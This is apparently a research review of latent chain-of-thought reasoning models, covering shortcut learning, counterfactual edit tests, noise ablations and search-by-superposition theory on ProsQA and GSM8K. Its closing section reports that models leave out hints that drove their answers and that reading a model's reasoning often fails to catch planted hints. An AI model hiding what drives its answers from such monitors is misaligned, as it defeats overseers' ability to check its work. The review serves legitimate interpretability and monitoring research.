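- Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data for ordinary Llama models. In one case, right answers always contained a date. Accuracy was often lower with more of the misleading data, but in some mathematical tasks it stayed the same or rose slightly.
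- *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted a cue while training agents by reinforcement learning. When the cue matched the use of a search tool in at least 80% of training examples, the agents began searching unnecessarily on maths problems. At 70% or below, they mostly did not.
- Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, argue that training on written reasoning does not remove such cues by itself, because a model can still respond directly to the wording of the question.

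Whether a model learns a cue therefore depends on the task and on how reliable the cue is, and a model can learn one through ordinary training. Cheng and Zhang's CoT model learned from complete written chains and still came to depend on link counts at the first step. To show that latent training makes shortcuts more likely, researchers would have to train Coconut and CoT models on the same planted cue for the same number of epochs. A cue that is right only some of the time would be a better test, because neither model gains anything from reasoning if the cue is always right.

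## Training conditions that create or prevent shortcuts

Coconut and the CoT model were trained on the same 17,886 ProsQA questions, but an edit that changes the right answer usually changes the CoT model's answer and rarely changes Coconut's. The questions alone cannot explain this difference, so researchers have looked for its cause in how the models were trained. They mostly measure whether a model's answers follow an edit and whether the model needs its latent steps. A training condition can affect one of these without affecting the other.

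### Removing the last written step

Jin and colleagues saved Coconut after every epoch and tested each version on their edited questions. Over training stages 2 and 3 (epochs 11 to 20), accuracy on the unedited questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while CFR, the share of right answers that change as they should after an edit, fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The table shows how many of the 405 question pairs showed each behaviour.

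| Epoch | Latent steps | Right on both versions | Right on the original, then repeats the old answer | Accuracy on originals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 198 | 42 | 67.9 |
| 15 | 2 | 220 | 41 | 79.5 |
| 16 | 3 | 128 | 157 | 83.7 |
| 17 | 3 | 75 | 259 | 88.1 |
| 20 | 3 | 104 | 240 | 90.6 |
| 30 | 5 | 78 | 312 | 96.8 |
| 48 | 6 | 65 | 326 | 96.5 |

The sharpest change came at epoch 16, when questions with three-step chains lost their last written step. CFR fell most on those questions and less on questions with longer chains, which still had some written steps. The model generally lost responsiveness on each chain length at the stage when the chain became fully latent, or one stage earlier. The CoT model showed no such decline.

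The drop in CFR at epoch 16 could have come from longer training rather than the change to stage 3, so Jin and colleagues ran a version that stayed in stage 2 for six extra epochs. Its CFR stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 during the delay, then fell from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first epoch of stage 3, and from 0.63 to 0.25 on three-step chains. CFR also fell sharply at epoch 16 in two more runs of the original schedule with different random seeds. These results are good evidence that the change of stage causes the drop.

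In stage 2, Coconut still writes the last link of Tom's chain, so it can follow an edit to that link by looking up one statement, as the CoT model can. About five in six edits change the last link, so the high CFR in stage 2 probably reflects this written lookup more than the latent steps. In stage 3, Coconut no longer writes that link, and the training doesn't require it to look up the statement.

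This also weakens one of the tests described earlier, where swapping latent steps between the original and edited versions changed almost no answers. At epoch 15, the two latent steps cover the first two links, which are usually the same in both versions, so a swap should change nothing even if the model relies on those steps. About half of the swaps that could have been informative came from that epoch.

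CODI, which uses six latent steps from the beginning, never had the responsiveness that Coconut lost. Its CFR was zero after the first epoch and stayed below 0.01 through epoch 18. CODI writes out full chains in its teacher task throughout training, so practice with written chains does not by itself make a model's immediate answers follow the links.

### Sensitivity to noise during training

Jin and colleagues also replaced all of Coconut's latent steps with random vectors of the same length as the originals, a much gentler intervention than the noise Cui and colleagues used. This changed 13.9% of the answers at epoch 6, 6.5% at epoch 15, and none by epoch 48. The number of latent steps grew from one to six over the same period, so the model became less sensitive even as the intervention replaced more of its computation.

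On Llama, noise sensitivity and CFR correlated at 0.888 across ten checkpoints. That is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that decline during training will correlate.

A comparison of individual questions is more useful. Jin and colleagues picked out 68 pairs on which the model stopped following the edit at epoch 16, and 41 pairs on which it followed the edit at both epoch 15 and epoch 48. They then measured how much noise reduced the model's preference for its own answer on the edited question, as a difference in log probability:

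| Pairs | Epoch 15 | Epoch 16 | Epoch 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped following the edit (68) | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Followed it at epochs 15 and 48 (41) | 1.93 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Both groups became insensitive to noise, so that cannot explain why the first group stopped following edits. By epoch 48, the model correctly answered both versions of the questions in the second group with almost no help from its latent steps. It may have followed the links within its layers, but these are only 41 of 405 pairs, few enough that some other rule could account for them.

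### Two options or an open answer

ProsQA questions have two answer options, whereas GSM8K answers are normally numbers. To test whether this difference matters, Jin and colleagues made a two-option version of GSM8K, in which the model answers with a letter. They trained one Coconut model on each version of GSM8K, using the same 385,620 training problems and schedule.

| Share of answers that change (%) | Two options, early | Two options, late | Open, early | Open, late |
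|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent steps replaced with noise | 31.6 | 10.1 | 64.1 | 87.4 |
| Latent steps replaced with another question's | 33.3 | 11.3 | 88.7 | 93.2 |

The levels are not directly comparable, because a model that lost all its information and guessed would repeat its old letter about half the time but almost never the same number. But the two models moved in opposite directions, and the two-option model ended far below the 50% expected from guessing. By the rates Jin and colleagues report, it would still answer about 82% of the problems correctly with noise in place of its latent steps.

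This result suggests that the answer format, and not just the difficulty of doing arithmetic in one pass, may explain why GSM8K needed latent steps in earlier experiments and ProsQA did not. Choosing between two numbers can be much easier than calculating one. Some of the wrong options were intermediate results from the solution, and others were the right answer doubled, halved or shifted by 1 or 10. In the yogurt problem, whose answer is $75, a rough estimate can rule out $150 but not $76. Nobody seems to have checked how many of these problems a solver could answer by estimation.

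The ranking of the methods also depended on the format. Coconut beat CoT with two options (86.8% against 82.8%) but lost with open answers (35.6% against 44.6%). Coconut's original lead over CoT on ProsQA may therefore also be partly due to the two-option format. The evidence is limited because Jin and colleagues trained each model once, from different CoT starting points, and the wrong options could themselves provide cues.

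### Targets for the latent steps

Cui and colleagues attribute shortcuts to weak supervision, in which training evaluates only what comes after the latent steps, as in Coconut and CODI. Under strong supervision, the latent steps have their own targets. CoLaR trains each latent step to match the average vector of several consecutive tokens in the written reasoning. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that must reconstruct each written step from the corresponding latent step. Cui and colleagues added SIM-CoT to CODI, so comparing CODI with and without it is the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. The table shows accuracy, in percent, before and after heavy noise.

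| Method | ProsQA, Llama | ProsQA, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 100 → 99.6 | 80.8 → 80.8 | 55.6 → 27.5 | 43.6 → 8.9 |
| SIM-CoT | 100 → 97.6 | 80.6 → 75.6 | 56.0 → 10.1 | 42.2 → 7.1 |
| CoLaR | 98.2 → 60.9 | 77.5 → 46.8 | 25.2 → 3.3 | 18.4 → 2.8 |

CoLaR fits the theory, since noise lowers its ProsQA accuracy towards the 50% expected from guessing. SIM-CoT does not, because noise lowers its ProsQA accuracy by at most 5 points even though its latent steps have explicit targets. Adding those targets to CODI made a large difference in only one of the four cases, GSM8K on Llama.

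A latent step can contain information that the answer doesn't depend on, which could explain the exception. A decoder can force the first latent step to contain "terpus", but the model still has access to the question when it answers. If it can get "lempus" from the question, it doesn't need to use the latent step. CoLaR differs from the other methods in more than the strength of its supervision, so its dependence on the latent steps may have another cause. That dependence also comes with by far the lowest accuracy on GSM8K.

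Cui and colleagues argue that strong supervision prevents shortcuts but leaves latent steps less able to hold several possibilities. To measure this ability, they sampled 100 answers to each GSM8K problem and counted the distinct ones. On GPT-2, CoLaR averaged 3.2 distinct answers, while the other methods averaged between 13 and 16. On Llama, however, CoLaR averaged 7.6 and CODI 6.4. SIM-CoT's answers were also slightly more varied than CODI's on both models. The evidence for the trade-off therefore comes mostly from CoLaR on GPT-2.

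Giving latent steps intermediate targets can raise accuracy. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that on PrOntoQA, a model with such targets scored 97.4%, while one whose latent steps were trained only through the final answer scored 78.6%, the same as a model that answers immediately. But a higher score does not show that the answer depends on the steps, as SIM-CoT illustrates. PrOntoQA also has a strong surface cue, which intermediate targets might make easier to learn.

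### Models trained from scratch

All the models in the last two comparisons started from pretrained networks. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained transformers from random weights, on a simplified ProsQA in which each node is a single token. The two-layer model in their main experiment scored 94.5% with its latent steps and 13.8% without them, whereas fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 99.0% either way.

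The 13.8% score makes the dependence on latent steps look stronger than it is, because guessing between the two options would score about 50%. Latent steps still clearly help networks this small. Zhu and colleagues found that a two-layer model without them solved only about 75% of similar questions.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say in their main text that models trained from scratch keep relying on latent steps as they get deeper, but this pattern is less clear in their repeat runs. The table shows average accuracy over three seeds, in percent, with the standard deviation of the gap.

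| Layers | With latent steps | Without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 | 30.9 | 65.1 ± 9.0 |
| 4 | 96.9 | 33.2 | 63.7 ± 23.7 |
| 8 | 83.4 | 67.9 | 15.4 ± 3.1 |
| 12 | 71.7 | 54.4 | 17.3 ± 26.8 |

Deeper models relied on their latent steps much less on average, as we would expect if they can follow more links in a single pass. But the 12-layer models still scored well below fine-tuned GPT-2, which has the same number of layers, and their scores varied widely between runs. Depth makes it possible to skip the latent steps, but pretraining or the training recipe must explain why GPT-2 does so with almost no errors.

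Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that latent steps helped a wide, shallow network much more than a narrow, deep one. With both networks at about 15 million parameters, the wide two-layer network scored 96.0% with latent steps and 30.9% without, while the narrow 12-layer network scored 72.4% with them and 70.0% without. A latent step is one vector, and in a narrow network that vector has less room for a set of candidate nodes.

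The fine-tuned models and the models trained from scratch differed in their training targets as well as in pretraining, so comparing them does not establish that pretraining causes the bypass. Fine-tuned Coconut learns to write the whole remainder of the chain, including the answer, at every stage. The models trained from scratch follow Zhu and colleagues' recipe and predict only the *i*th node after *i* latent steps, so the answer is not a target until they have taken enough steps to reach it. Zhu and colleagues also mixed in 10% of examples from the previous stage. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that pretraining does play a role, by making models commit to a single token.

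Those targets do not have to be on the correct path. In one variant, Zhu and colleagues replaced the *i*th node of the intended chain with a random node *i* links from the root, and the model still reached near-perfect accuracy. In both versions, the target moves one level deeper at each stage, so a model cannot match the targets by working out the answer and repeating it.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 with these targets would show whether pretraining or the training recipe matters more. Cui and colleagues came close to running this experiment when they tried to repair Coconut.

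### Longer chains and no second look at the question

Cheng and Zhang trained five four-layer networks from scratch, including two latent models that were given no intermediate targets. The training set was 400,000 questions from ProsQA-Ext, their extended version of ProsQA, with chains of three to six links. They then tested the networks on chains of seven to twelve links. Both latent models were nearly perfect on the short chains, and the pause-token model was close behind. On the long chains, the latent models were clearly ahead of the pause-token and no-CoT models, and the CoT model did worst.

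How much this test proves depends on whether the questions contain cues. Cheng and Zhang's two statements about this seemed hard to reconcile earlier, but their appendix shows how both can be true. For all questions, they assigned names at random, shuffled the statements and balanced the order of the options, so words and positions don't help predict the answer. But they sampled the training graphs to resemble ProsQA's in size, chain length and number of shortest paths, they reused ProsQA's graphs for the short test questions, and link counts remain informative in both sets.

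A separate program builds the long graphs. For a chain length of *H*, it works as follows:

1. It lays out two unconnected chains of *H* links, each with its own starting node.
2. It attaches 13 − *H* side nodes to each chain.
3. It adds random links into the side nodes until the graph has 38 links.
4. It asks about one of the starting nodes, and uses the ends of the two chains as the options.

In the long questions, extra links go only into side nodes, so both options always have exactly one incoming link. This removes the cue that the no-CoT and pause-token models relied on in the matched-pair tests. These models' accuracy may have dropped because the chains were longer, because the cue was gone, or both, and the test does not separate these explanations.

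The CoT model's failure is harder to explain by cues, and more likely happened because the model had never written a proof of more than six steps. The model prefers first steps with few incoming links, which should help in the long graphs. With a chain length of 12, each chain has one side node, and the two side nodes share all 12 extra links. The wrong first step then has about seven incoming links, while the right one has only one.

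The result is good evidence that the latent models learned a general search. They had six latent steps for chains of up to twelve links, so they must have covered more than one link per step. Cheng and Zhang also identified the parts responsible for the answers of the bottleneck model, which has to answer from its latent steps alone. They kept 8 of its 20 attention heads and feed-forward blocks active during the latent steps and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The reduced model made the same choice as the full one on 90.9% of new long questions, compared with 55.8% for random sets of eight. One of the heads they kept finds statements that begin with a node the model has already reached and retrieves the node at the end of each statement.

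Hao and colleagues had also trained a model with latent steps and no written chains, but it scored only 76.1% on ProsQA. Cheng and Zhang succeeded with a similar method and about 22 times as many questions, which suggests that the amount of data matters. With 17,886 answers, a surface cue may be the easiest thing to learn, while a much larger set may contain enough exceptions to the cue that searching works better. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies differ in many other ways.

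The bottleneck model, whose access to the question was blocked, was only slightly more accurate on long chains than the latent model that could still read everything, but the two differed more internally. When Cheng and Zhang copied latent steps between questions with different answers, the bottleneck model showed a clear step-by-step pattern, in which changes further along the chain affected the answer only at later latent steps. The pattern was much fainter in the other latent model.

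Work on images supports the idea that models use latent steps when they have no alternative. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) finds that existing models largely ignore the latent steps that are supposed to represent an intermediate image. When the researchers masked the training images so that only the latent steps contained the necessary information, the model learned to rely on those steps. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) describes a more gradual method that blocks access to the image and question while the model generates its answer, and does so more often as training goes on.

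### Repairing Coconut

Cui and colleagues made two changes to Coconut's schedule. The first reuses examples from earlier stages. At stage 3, for instance, 40% of the examples come from that stage and 60% from stages 0 to 2. The second trains the model in the early stages to predict only the next step, not the rest of the chain or the answer. They hoped that hiding the answer would keep the model from learning to jump straight to it from the question. The table shows accuracy on ProsQA with GPT-2, in percent.

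| Training | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Coconut | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Reused examples | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Next step only | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Both | 93.6 | 4.4 |

Neither change did much alone, but together they made the model unable to answer under noise. The 4.4% result is too low to come from lost information alone, so it doesn't measure how much the model relies on its latent steps. Still, the two changes bring Coconut close to Zhu and colleagues' recipe, and a pretrained GPT-2 then behaves much like the models trained from scratch when it loses its latent steps. This makes the training targets a more likely cause of the bypass than pretraining.

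Jin and colleagues tried two other changes. One replays earlier stages, much like Cui and colleagues' first change. The other trains every latent step to predict the first token of the category that the replaced step reached. For Tom, the three targets would be the first tokens of terpus, brimpus and lempus. Jin and colleagues started from epoch 5, before Coconut had any latent steps, and used a shorter schedule. The last two columns show the results when the finished model took only two latent steps and wrote out the rest.

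| Training | Accuracy, all latent (%) | CFR, all latent | Accuracy, partly written (%) | CFR, partly written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6 | 0.10 | 89.5 | 0.10 |
| Targets for latent steps | 95.6 | 0.30 | 84.6 | 0.27 |
| Replay | 91.7 | 0.09 | 83.6 | 0.53 |
| Both | 95.8 | 0.28 | 88.0 | 0.56 |

Targets tripled CFR and also improved accuracy, so a model can become more responsive without becoming less accurate. But the resulting CFR of 0.30 is still well below the 0.5 of random guessing and the CoT model's 0.725, so the repaired model usually repeats its old answer after an edit. Replay helped only when the model wrote out some of its steps. This fits the explanation that the early responsiveness came from the written lookup, which replay preserves but does not transfer to the latent steps.

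Two results suggest that replay alone does little to make GPT-2 depend on its latent steps. Aswal and colleagues' mixed-stage variant, which replays other stages, lost only about 4 points on ProsQA when they removed its latent steps. Cui and colleagues' model with reused examples scored 94.8% under noise. Jin and colleagues did not disrupt the latent steps of their replay model.

### Whether more dependence means better reasoning

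Most of these repairs aim to make the answer depend on the intermediate steps. Aswal and colleagues warn that such dependence does not show that the steps contain faithful reasoning. A latent step could hold only the result of comparing the options' incoming links. If the model had no other way to find the answer, adding noise to that step would reduce it to guessing, even though the step held only a shortcut.

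The answer from Cheng and Zhang's CoT model depends on its written steps, but the model relies on link counts to choose the first step and does worse than all the other models on long chains. On ProsQA, CoLaR depends on its latent steps more than CODI does, yet it is less accurate on both benchmarks. Cheng and Zhang's unrestricted latent model generalises nearly as well as the bottleneck model, although its answers depend less clearly on individual latent steps.

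The evidence for the bottleneck model is convincing because it comes from several kinds of test. The model handles chains twice as long as those it trained on, it responds little to changes in link counts, and copying in a latent step from its run on another graph can switch its answer to that graph's answer. The published evidence for the repaired Coconut models is narrower. Cui and colleagues tested theirs with noise and found it easier to disrupt, while Jin and colleagues tested theirs with edits to the chain and found that it follows more of them. These results don't show whether either model has learned to search.

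## What high scores prove about step-by-step reasoning

Researchers often take a high score on a benchmark such as ProsQA as evidence that a model reasons in steps. The argument usually runs as follows:

1. The task requires a chain of inferences.
2. The model scores high on the task.
3. The model produces intermediate steps before it answers.
4. Therefore, the model reasons through those steps.

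### The premises and the inference

The argument works only if "requires" in the first premise means that a solver cannot find the answer to a ProsQA question without following the chain of links. The right answer does depend on that chain, but surface cues let a solver find it without following the chain on at least some questions. One can reply that the known cues are too weak to explain a score of 97%, so a model that scores this high is probably following some links. But it may follow them inside its layers, so the task may require inferences without requiring intermediate steps.

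The score in the second premise overstates how many questions a solver can answer without guessing, because each question has only two options. If a solver reliably answers a share *k* of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest, its average score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*s* − 1. By this measure, CoT's 77.5% on ProsQA corresponds to answering 55% of the questions without guessing, and Coconut's 97.0% corresponds to 94%.

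Coconut's result is still impressive after this correction. The more serious objection is that the same program generates the training and test questions, so a cue that works in one set will also work in the other. When Jin and colleagues edited the questions to make the other option correct, Coconut mostly repeated its old answer. Side effects of those edits may explain some of the failures, but if so, the score measures performance on one program's questions, not on graph search in general.

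The third premise is easy to check for written steps, but a latent step is a vector, and calling it a "thought" assumes part of what the argument is meant to show. The premise has better support in arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected latent steps into words on GSM8K and looked for a complete correct solution in which each calculation's inputs appeared before its result. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found one in 93% of the problems it got right, if numbers from the question also counted as inputs. When they looked for solutions to unrelated problems, they found one at most 8% of the time.

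They also changed numbers in the question to see whether the decoded results changed to match. Under their strictest criterion, they could confirm a full line of reasoning this way in 67% of the same model's correct answers. They note that this does not prove that the model uses those results to reach its answer.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the model may bypass its steps. How far a score supports the conclusion depends on how likely that score would be if the conclusion were false:

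*P*(high score | model uses its steps) / *P*(high score | model does not use them)

On ProsQA, a model trained on Coconut's schedule but without its latent reasoning steps scored 95.5%. A high ProsQA score is therefore about as likely without these steps as with them, so it is weak evidence of step-by-step reasoning. Coconut's score on GSM8K is better evidence, because it scored 34.1% and the same control scored 21.6%.

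A model might use its reasoning steps even if it could answer correctly without them. A high score can't show whether it does, so testing this would require changing the steps to see whether its answers change.

### Whether latent reasoning beats CoT

Coconut outperforms CoT on ProsQA in small models, but this advantage nearly disappears in larger ones. The table shows accuracy in percent from two replications.

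| Base model | Parameters | CoT | Coconut | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 74.2 | 98.0 | Dilgren and Wiegreffe |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 85.3 | 99.0 | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 72.7 | 93.3 | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 85.0 | 98.7 | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 95.2 | 97.6 | Dilgren and Wiegreffe |
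| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 98.3 | 100.0 | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues |

Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from small models' trouble writing correct chains. The results support the narrower claim that a small model does better on ProsQA if it learns from written chains and then stops writing them. Showing that latent steps themselves are better would require Coconut to beat both CoT and a model without latent steps, with all three trained on the same material for the same number of epochs. Coconut would also have to beat them on tasks with open answers, where CoT is currently ahead.

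### Whether it is more efficient

In the original results, Coconut averaged 14.2 tokens per ProsQA question, compared with 49.4 for CoT and 8.2 for the no-CoT model. Coconut's six latent steps account for the entire difference between 14.2 and 8.2. If the model can do without these steps, they are wasted computation, and it is more efficient on ProsQA to train the model on the schedule and then have it answer immediately.

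On GSM8K, where the latent steps matter, Coconut used about a third as many tokens as CoT but was less accurate (34.1% versus 42.9%). The evidence for CODI's efficiency is stronger. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests on GPT-2, CODI scored 42.2% with 12.3 tokens, while CoT scored 41.6% with 31.0. On Llama, CODI used less than half as many tokens as CoT but was 3.4 points less accurate. To show that they are more efficient in general, these methods would have to match CoT's accuracy with less total compute, including training.

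### Whether it performs breadth-first search

If latent steps carry out a search, they should hold several candidates at once, and each step should extend those candidates by one level. The answer should also depend on the candidates, so deleting the correct branch from a latent step should make the model fail. A control without feedback should not show the same pattern. Fine-tuned Coconut fails this last condition because the pause-token control reproduces its supposed search tree. Its answers also barely depend on the latent steps. The best support for latent search comes from theory and from small models trained from scratch.

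### How one vector can hold many paths

The proof by Zhu and colleagues that latent steps can carry out such a search uses a construction that gives each node *v* its own vector **u***ᵥ*, with all these vectors at right angles to one another and of length 1. Let *V*_c be the set of nodes within *c* links of the root. Then there are weights for a two-layer transformer that make the latent step after *c* rounds equal to

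**t**_c = (1/√|*V*_c|) Σ **u***ᵥ*, summed over all *v* in *V*_c.

Researchers call such a sum a *superposition*. In the Tom question, the first latent step contains Tom, terpus and dumpus, each with weight 1/√3. The second adds fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus, making seven nodes, each with weight 1/√7. The third adds lempus and yerpus, making nine nodes, each with weight 1/3.

The transformer computes each new latent step as follows:

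1. The first layer copies the start and end node of every link to a marker at the end of that link.
2. In the second layer, the current latent step attends to the links whose start node it already contains and adds their end nodes to the sum.
3. A final filter removes small stray contributions and makes the weights equal again.

To answer, the model compares the weights of the two options. After three steps, lempus has weight 1/3 and scrompus has 0.

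Zhu and colleagues have not proved that latent steps are strictly more powerful than written ones. The best guarantee known so far for written reasoning requires many more steps than latent reasoning does, but they leave open whether a written search could succeed with fewer.

The construction by Zhu and colleagues also needs vectors whose dimension grows with the vocabulary. Their simplified version of ProsQA easily meets this requirement, with about 40 tokens and 768-dimensional vectors. GPT-2 has the same number of dimensions for roughly 50,000 tokens, and it splits each category name into several pieces. Zhu and colleagues note that using directions that are only nearly at right angles could reduce the number of dimensions needed, so the theorem leaves open whether such a search is possible in GPT-2.

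They also trained a model, under conditions very different from those of the original Coconut:

| | Hao and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pretrained GPT-2 | Random weights |
| Layers | 12 | 2 |
| Length of chains | 3 to 6 links | 3 to 4 links |
| Category names | Several tokens each | One token each |
| Training target after *i* latent steps | Rest of the chain and the answer | The *i*th node |
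| Training | 50 epochs | 300 epochs |

The trained model behaved much as the construction predicts. At the first latent step, links from nodes it had reached received an average attention score of 2.12, against 0.04 for other links. By the fourth step, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, but links on the correct path still received 2.23. The model seems to search broadly at first and then favour the correct branch. Similar models lose most of their accuracy when the latent steps are removed. Together, these results are good evidence that a small model can learn to search in its latent steps.

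### Why training might produce a superposition

The existence of suitable weights does not explain how training finds them, especially when each training example shows only one path. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analyses this in a simplified two-layer model, where a single number, μ, controls how strongly a latent step attends to links from nodes it already contains. The model ignores the graph when μ is zero. If μ is very large, the latent step puts almost all its weight on the nodes with the most incoming links from the explored part of the graph.

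During training, μ changes at a rate proportional to

*d** − *F*(μ).

Here *d** is the number of links from explored nodes to the correct next node, and *F*(μ) is the average of each node's count of such links, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives the nodes. *F*(μ) rises with μ, and μ stops growing when *F*(μ) equals *d**. This happens at a finite value if some other node has more links from explored nodes than the correct one. Otherwise, μ grows without limit.

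At the third step of the Tom question, brimpus and lorpus each have two links from explored nodes, while lempus, the correct next node, has only one. A very large μ would leave lempus with almost no probability. Because training has to keep raising the probability of lempus, μ stays limited and the model keeps several candidates.

A model that searches in this way still gives more weight to nodes with more incoming links, so some sensitivity to link counts is compatible with real search. Following the counts when they conflict with the chain would be evidence against search.

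The proof uses a simplified form of attention and assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy links and that earlier latent steps already hold the right nodes. The accompanying experiment is reassuring because the model still scored 96.2% with randomly shuffled node labels, which removed any cue in the numbering, and because after training with two latent steps, it used the same pattern of attention at the third and fourth.

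### What pretrained models do with a superposition

None of this shows that a pretrained model will learn the same method, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found reasons to doubt that it will. They studied Soft Thinking, which needs no training and feeds a model the probability-weighted average of its possible next tokens instead of a single token. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, replacing the average with the single most likely token hardly changed the hidden states (their cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). But most of the averages were already close to a single token, so the replacement had little superposition to remove.

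They therefore gave Pythia-1B, another pretrained model, equal mixtures of several random tokens. In its last layers, the model still concentrated its probability on very few tokens, while a copy with random weights did not. The effect grew gradually over pretraining. This supports the idea that learning to predict one next token works against holding several candidates. But the test detects only candidates that show up as words, and a model could in principle keep a search frontier in some other form.

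### Later papers that rely on ProsQA

Zou and colleagues argue that latent reasoning explores well because it stays uncertain. They cite the original ProsQA scores and add two measurements of their own. One is the "Symbolic Index", the highest probability that a latent step gives to any token. It stayed below 0.6 on ProsQA, which they interpret as a sign that the model keeps several paths open.

A low maximum probability does not show whether the rest goes to valid next categories, unrelated names or punctuation. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found in Soft Thinking that the probability at uncertain steps was typically split between prepositions or punctuation marks, not between ideas.

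Zou and colleagues also added noise to the hidden states. Accuracy held up relatively well on ProsQA but fell quickly on GSM8K, which they explain by saying that exploratory tasks tolerate small deviations. A simpler explanation is that the model barely needs its latent steps on ProsQA. Cui and colleagues interpreted similar stability as a sign of a shortcut. The noise results alone cannot settle which interpretation is right, but the deletion experiments suggest that the model bypasses its latent steps rather than using them to explore.

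Their theory does not clearly predict the result either. They argue that uncertain steps are fragile because the gap Δ between the two highest token scores satisfies Δ ≥ log(*I*/(1 − *I*)), where *I* is the Symbolic Index. But this is only a lower limit, so a low index does not imply a fragile step. If one token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the limit is zero, but the actual gap is log 50, or about 3.9.

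They also claim to prove that latent reasoning needs a training schedule that starts from written chains. But the theorem assumes most of its conclusion, namely that a model trained without this schedule learns from latent states that are worse than ideal. Cheng and Zhang trained latent models without any written chains, and these models became nearly perfect on short questions.

Negative results on ProsQA can also be overinterpreted. A model that can solve ProsQA in one pass does not need superposition there, so its failure to use superposition is weak evidence about tasks it cannot solve in one pass. This weakens Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' argument that if fine-tuned models fail to use superposition even on a task designed for it, larger models and harder benchmarks may not help.

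### Written reasoning

Written steps avoid some of these problems, because the model reads its own text before answering and a researcher can edit that text. But an answer can depend on the text without depending on the reasoning in it. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) gave small models altered versions of their own solutions to GSM8K problems and had them complete only the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems the models had originally solved.

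| Text before the final answer | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps, wrong final number | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| Right steps, wrong final number | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| No reasoning | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| Right steps, cut off before the final number | 39.9 | 18.3 |
| Wrong steps, right final number | 100 | 99.1 |

The models mostly copied the last number, whatever came before it. They could make some use of the earlier steps, as the fourth row shows, but only when there was no final number to copy.

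This is weaker evidence against written reasoning than it may seem, because a model that works out the answer in its last step should copy that result. Liu's experiment starts after the chain is complete, so it doesn't show how the model computed the number, and Liu makes no claim about that. Copying also depends on model size and task. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied an inserted wrong number at most 30% of the time, and on tasks other than arithmetic, shuffling the steps did much more damage.

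If a researcher corrupts a middle step in a model's written reasoning but leaves the final sentence alone, the answer may stay the same simply because the model copied it from that sentence. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests the reverse case, where every step is right but the last sentence gives a wrong answer, and finds that models tend to follow that sentence. Neither test shows whether the model needed the earlier steps when it wrote the reasoning itself.

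*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examines that earlier stage, using short arithmetic problems with an intermediate value *b*. Before the model began its chain, the researchers replaced its hidden state at the end of *b*'s equation with the state from another problem. The model then wrote the other problem's *b* in 96% of cases. Replacing only the part of the state that represented a digit copied from the equation had the same effect, while replacing the part that represented *b* itself, apart from that digit, worked in only 2% of cases. The model therefore seems to carry the inputs forward and calculate *b* as it writes, which would make the written chain part of the calculation in this setting.

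### Larger models and monitoring

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against treating written reasoning as an explanation of a model's answer. To count as an explanation, they say, the reasoning must be sound, affect the answer and leave out no important cause. A benchmark score doesn't directly test any of these conditions. In one experiment they cite, researchers put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

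These models date from early 2025, and most of the paper's other evidence is about as old or comes from smaller models. This evidence shows that capable models can leave out what drove their answers, but not how often the strongest models of late 2026 do so.

Barez and colleagues also present the main counterargument, that a model needs its written steps to solve hard enough tasks. They accept that this can happen and recommend judging each task separately. The ProsQA results suggest that the model matters as much as the task, because two-layer networks need latent steps for a search that a fine-tuned GPT-2 can do without them. As models learn to do more in one pass, a benchmark that once required intermediate steps may stop requiring them, even though its questions and scores look the same.

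Reading a model's reasoning can help monitor it even when the reasoning is incomplete, because part of the text may reveal a harmful plan. But a plausible chain is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read a 3-billion-parameter model's solutions to coding problems for signs of a subtle planted hint, GPT-4o scored 0.384 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms (1 is perfect). Tracking how early the 3-billion-parameter model settled on its answer scored 0.748. With an obvious hint, the two methods did about equally well, at 0.627 and 0.633.
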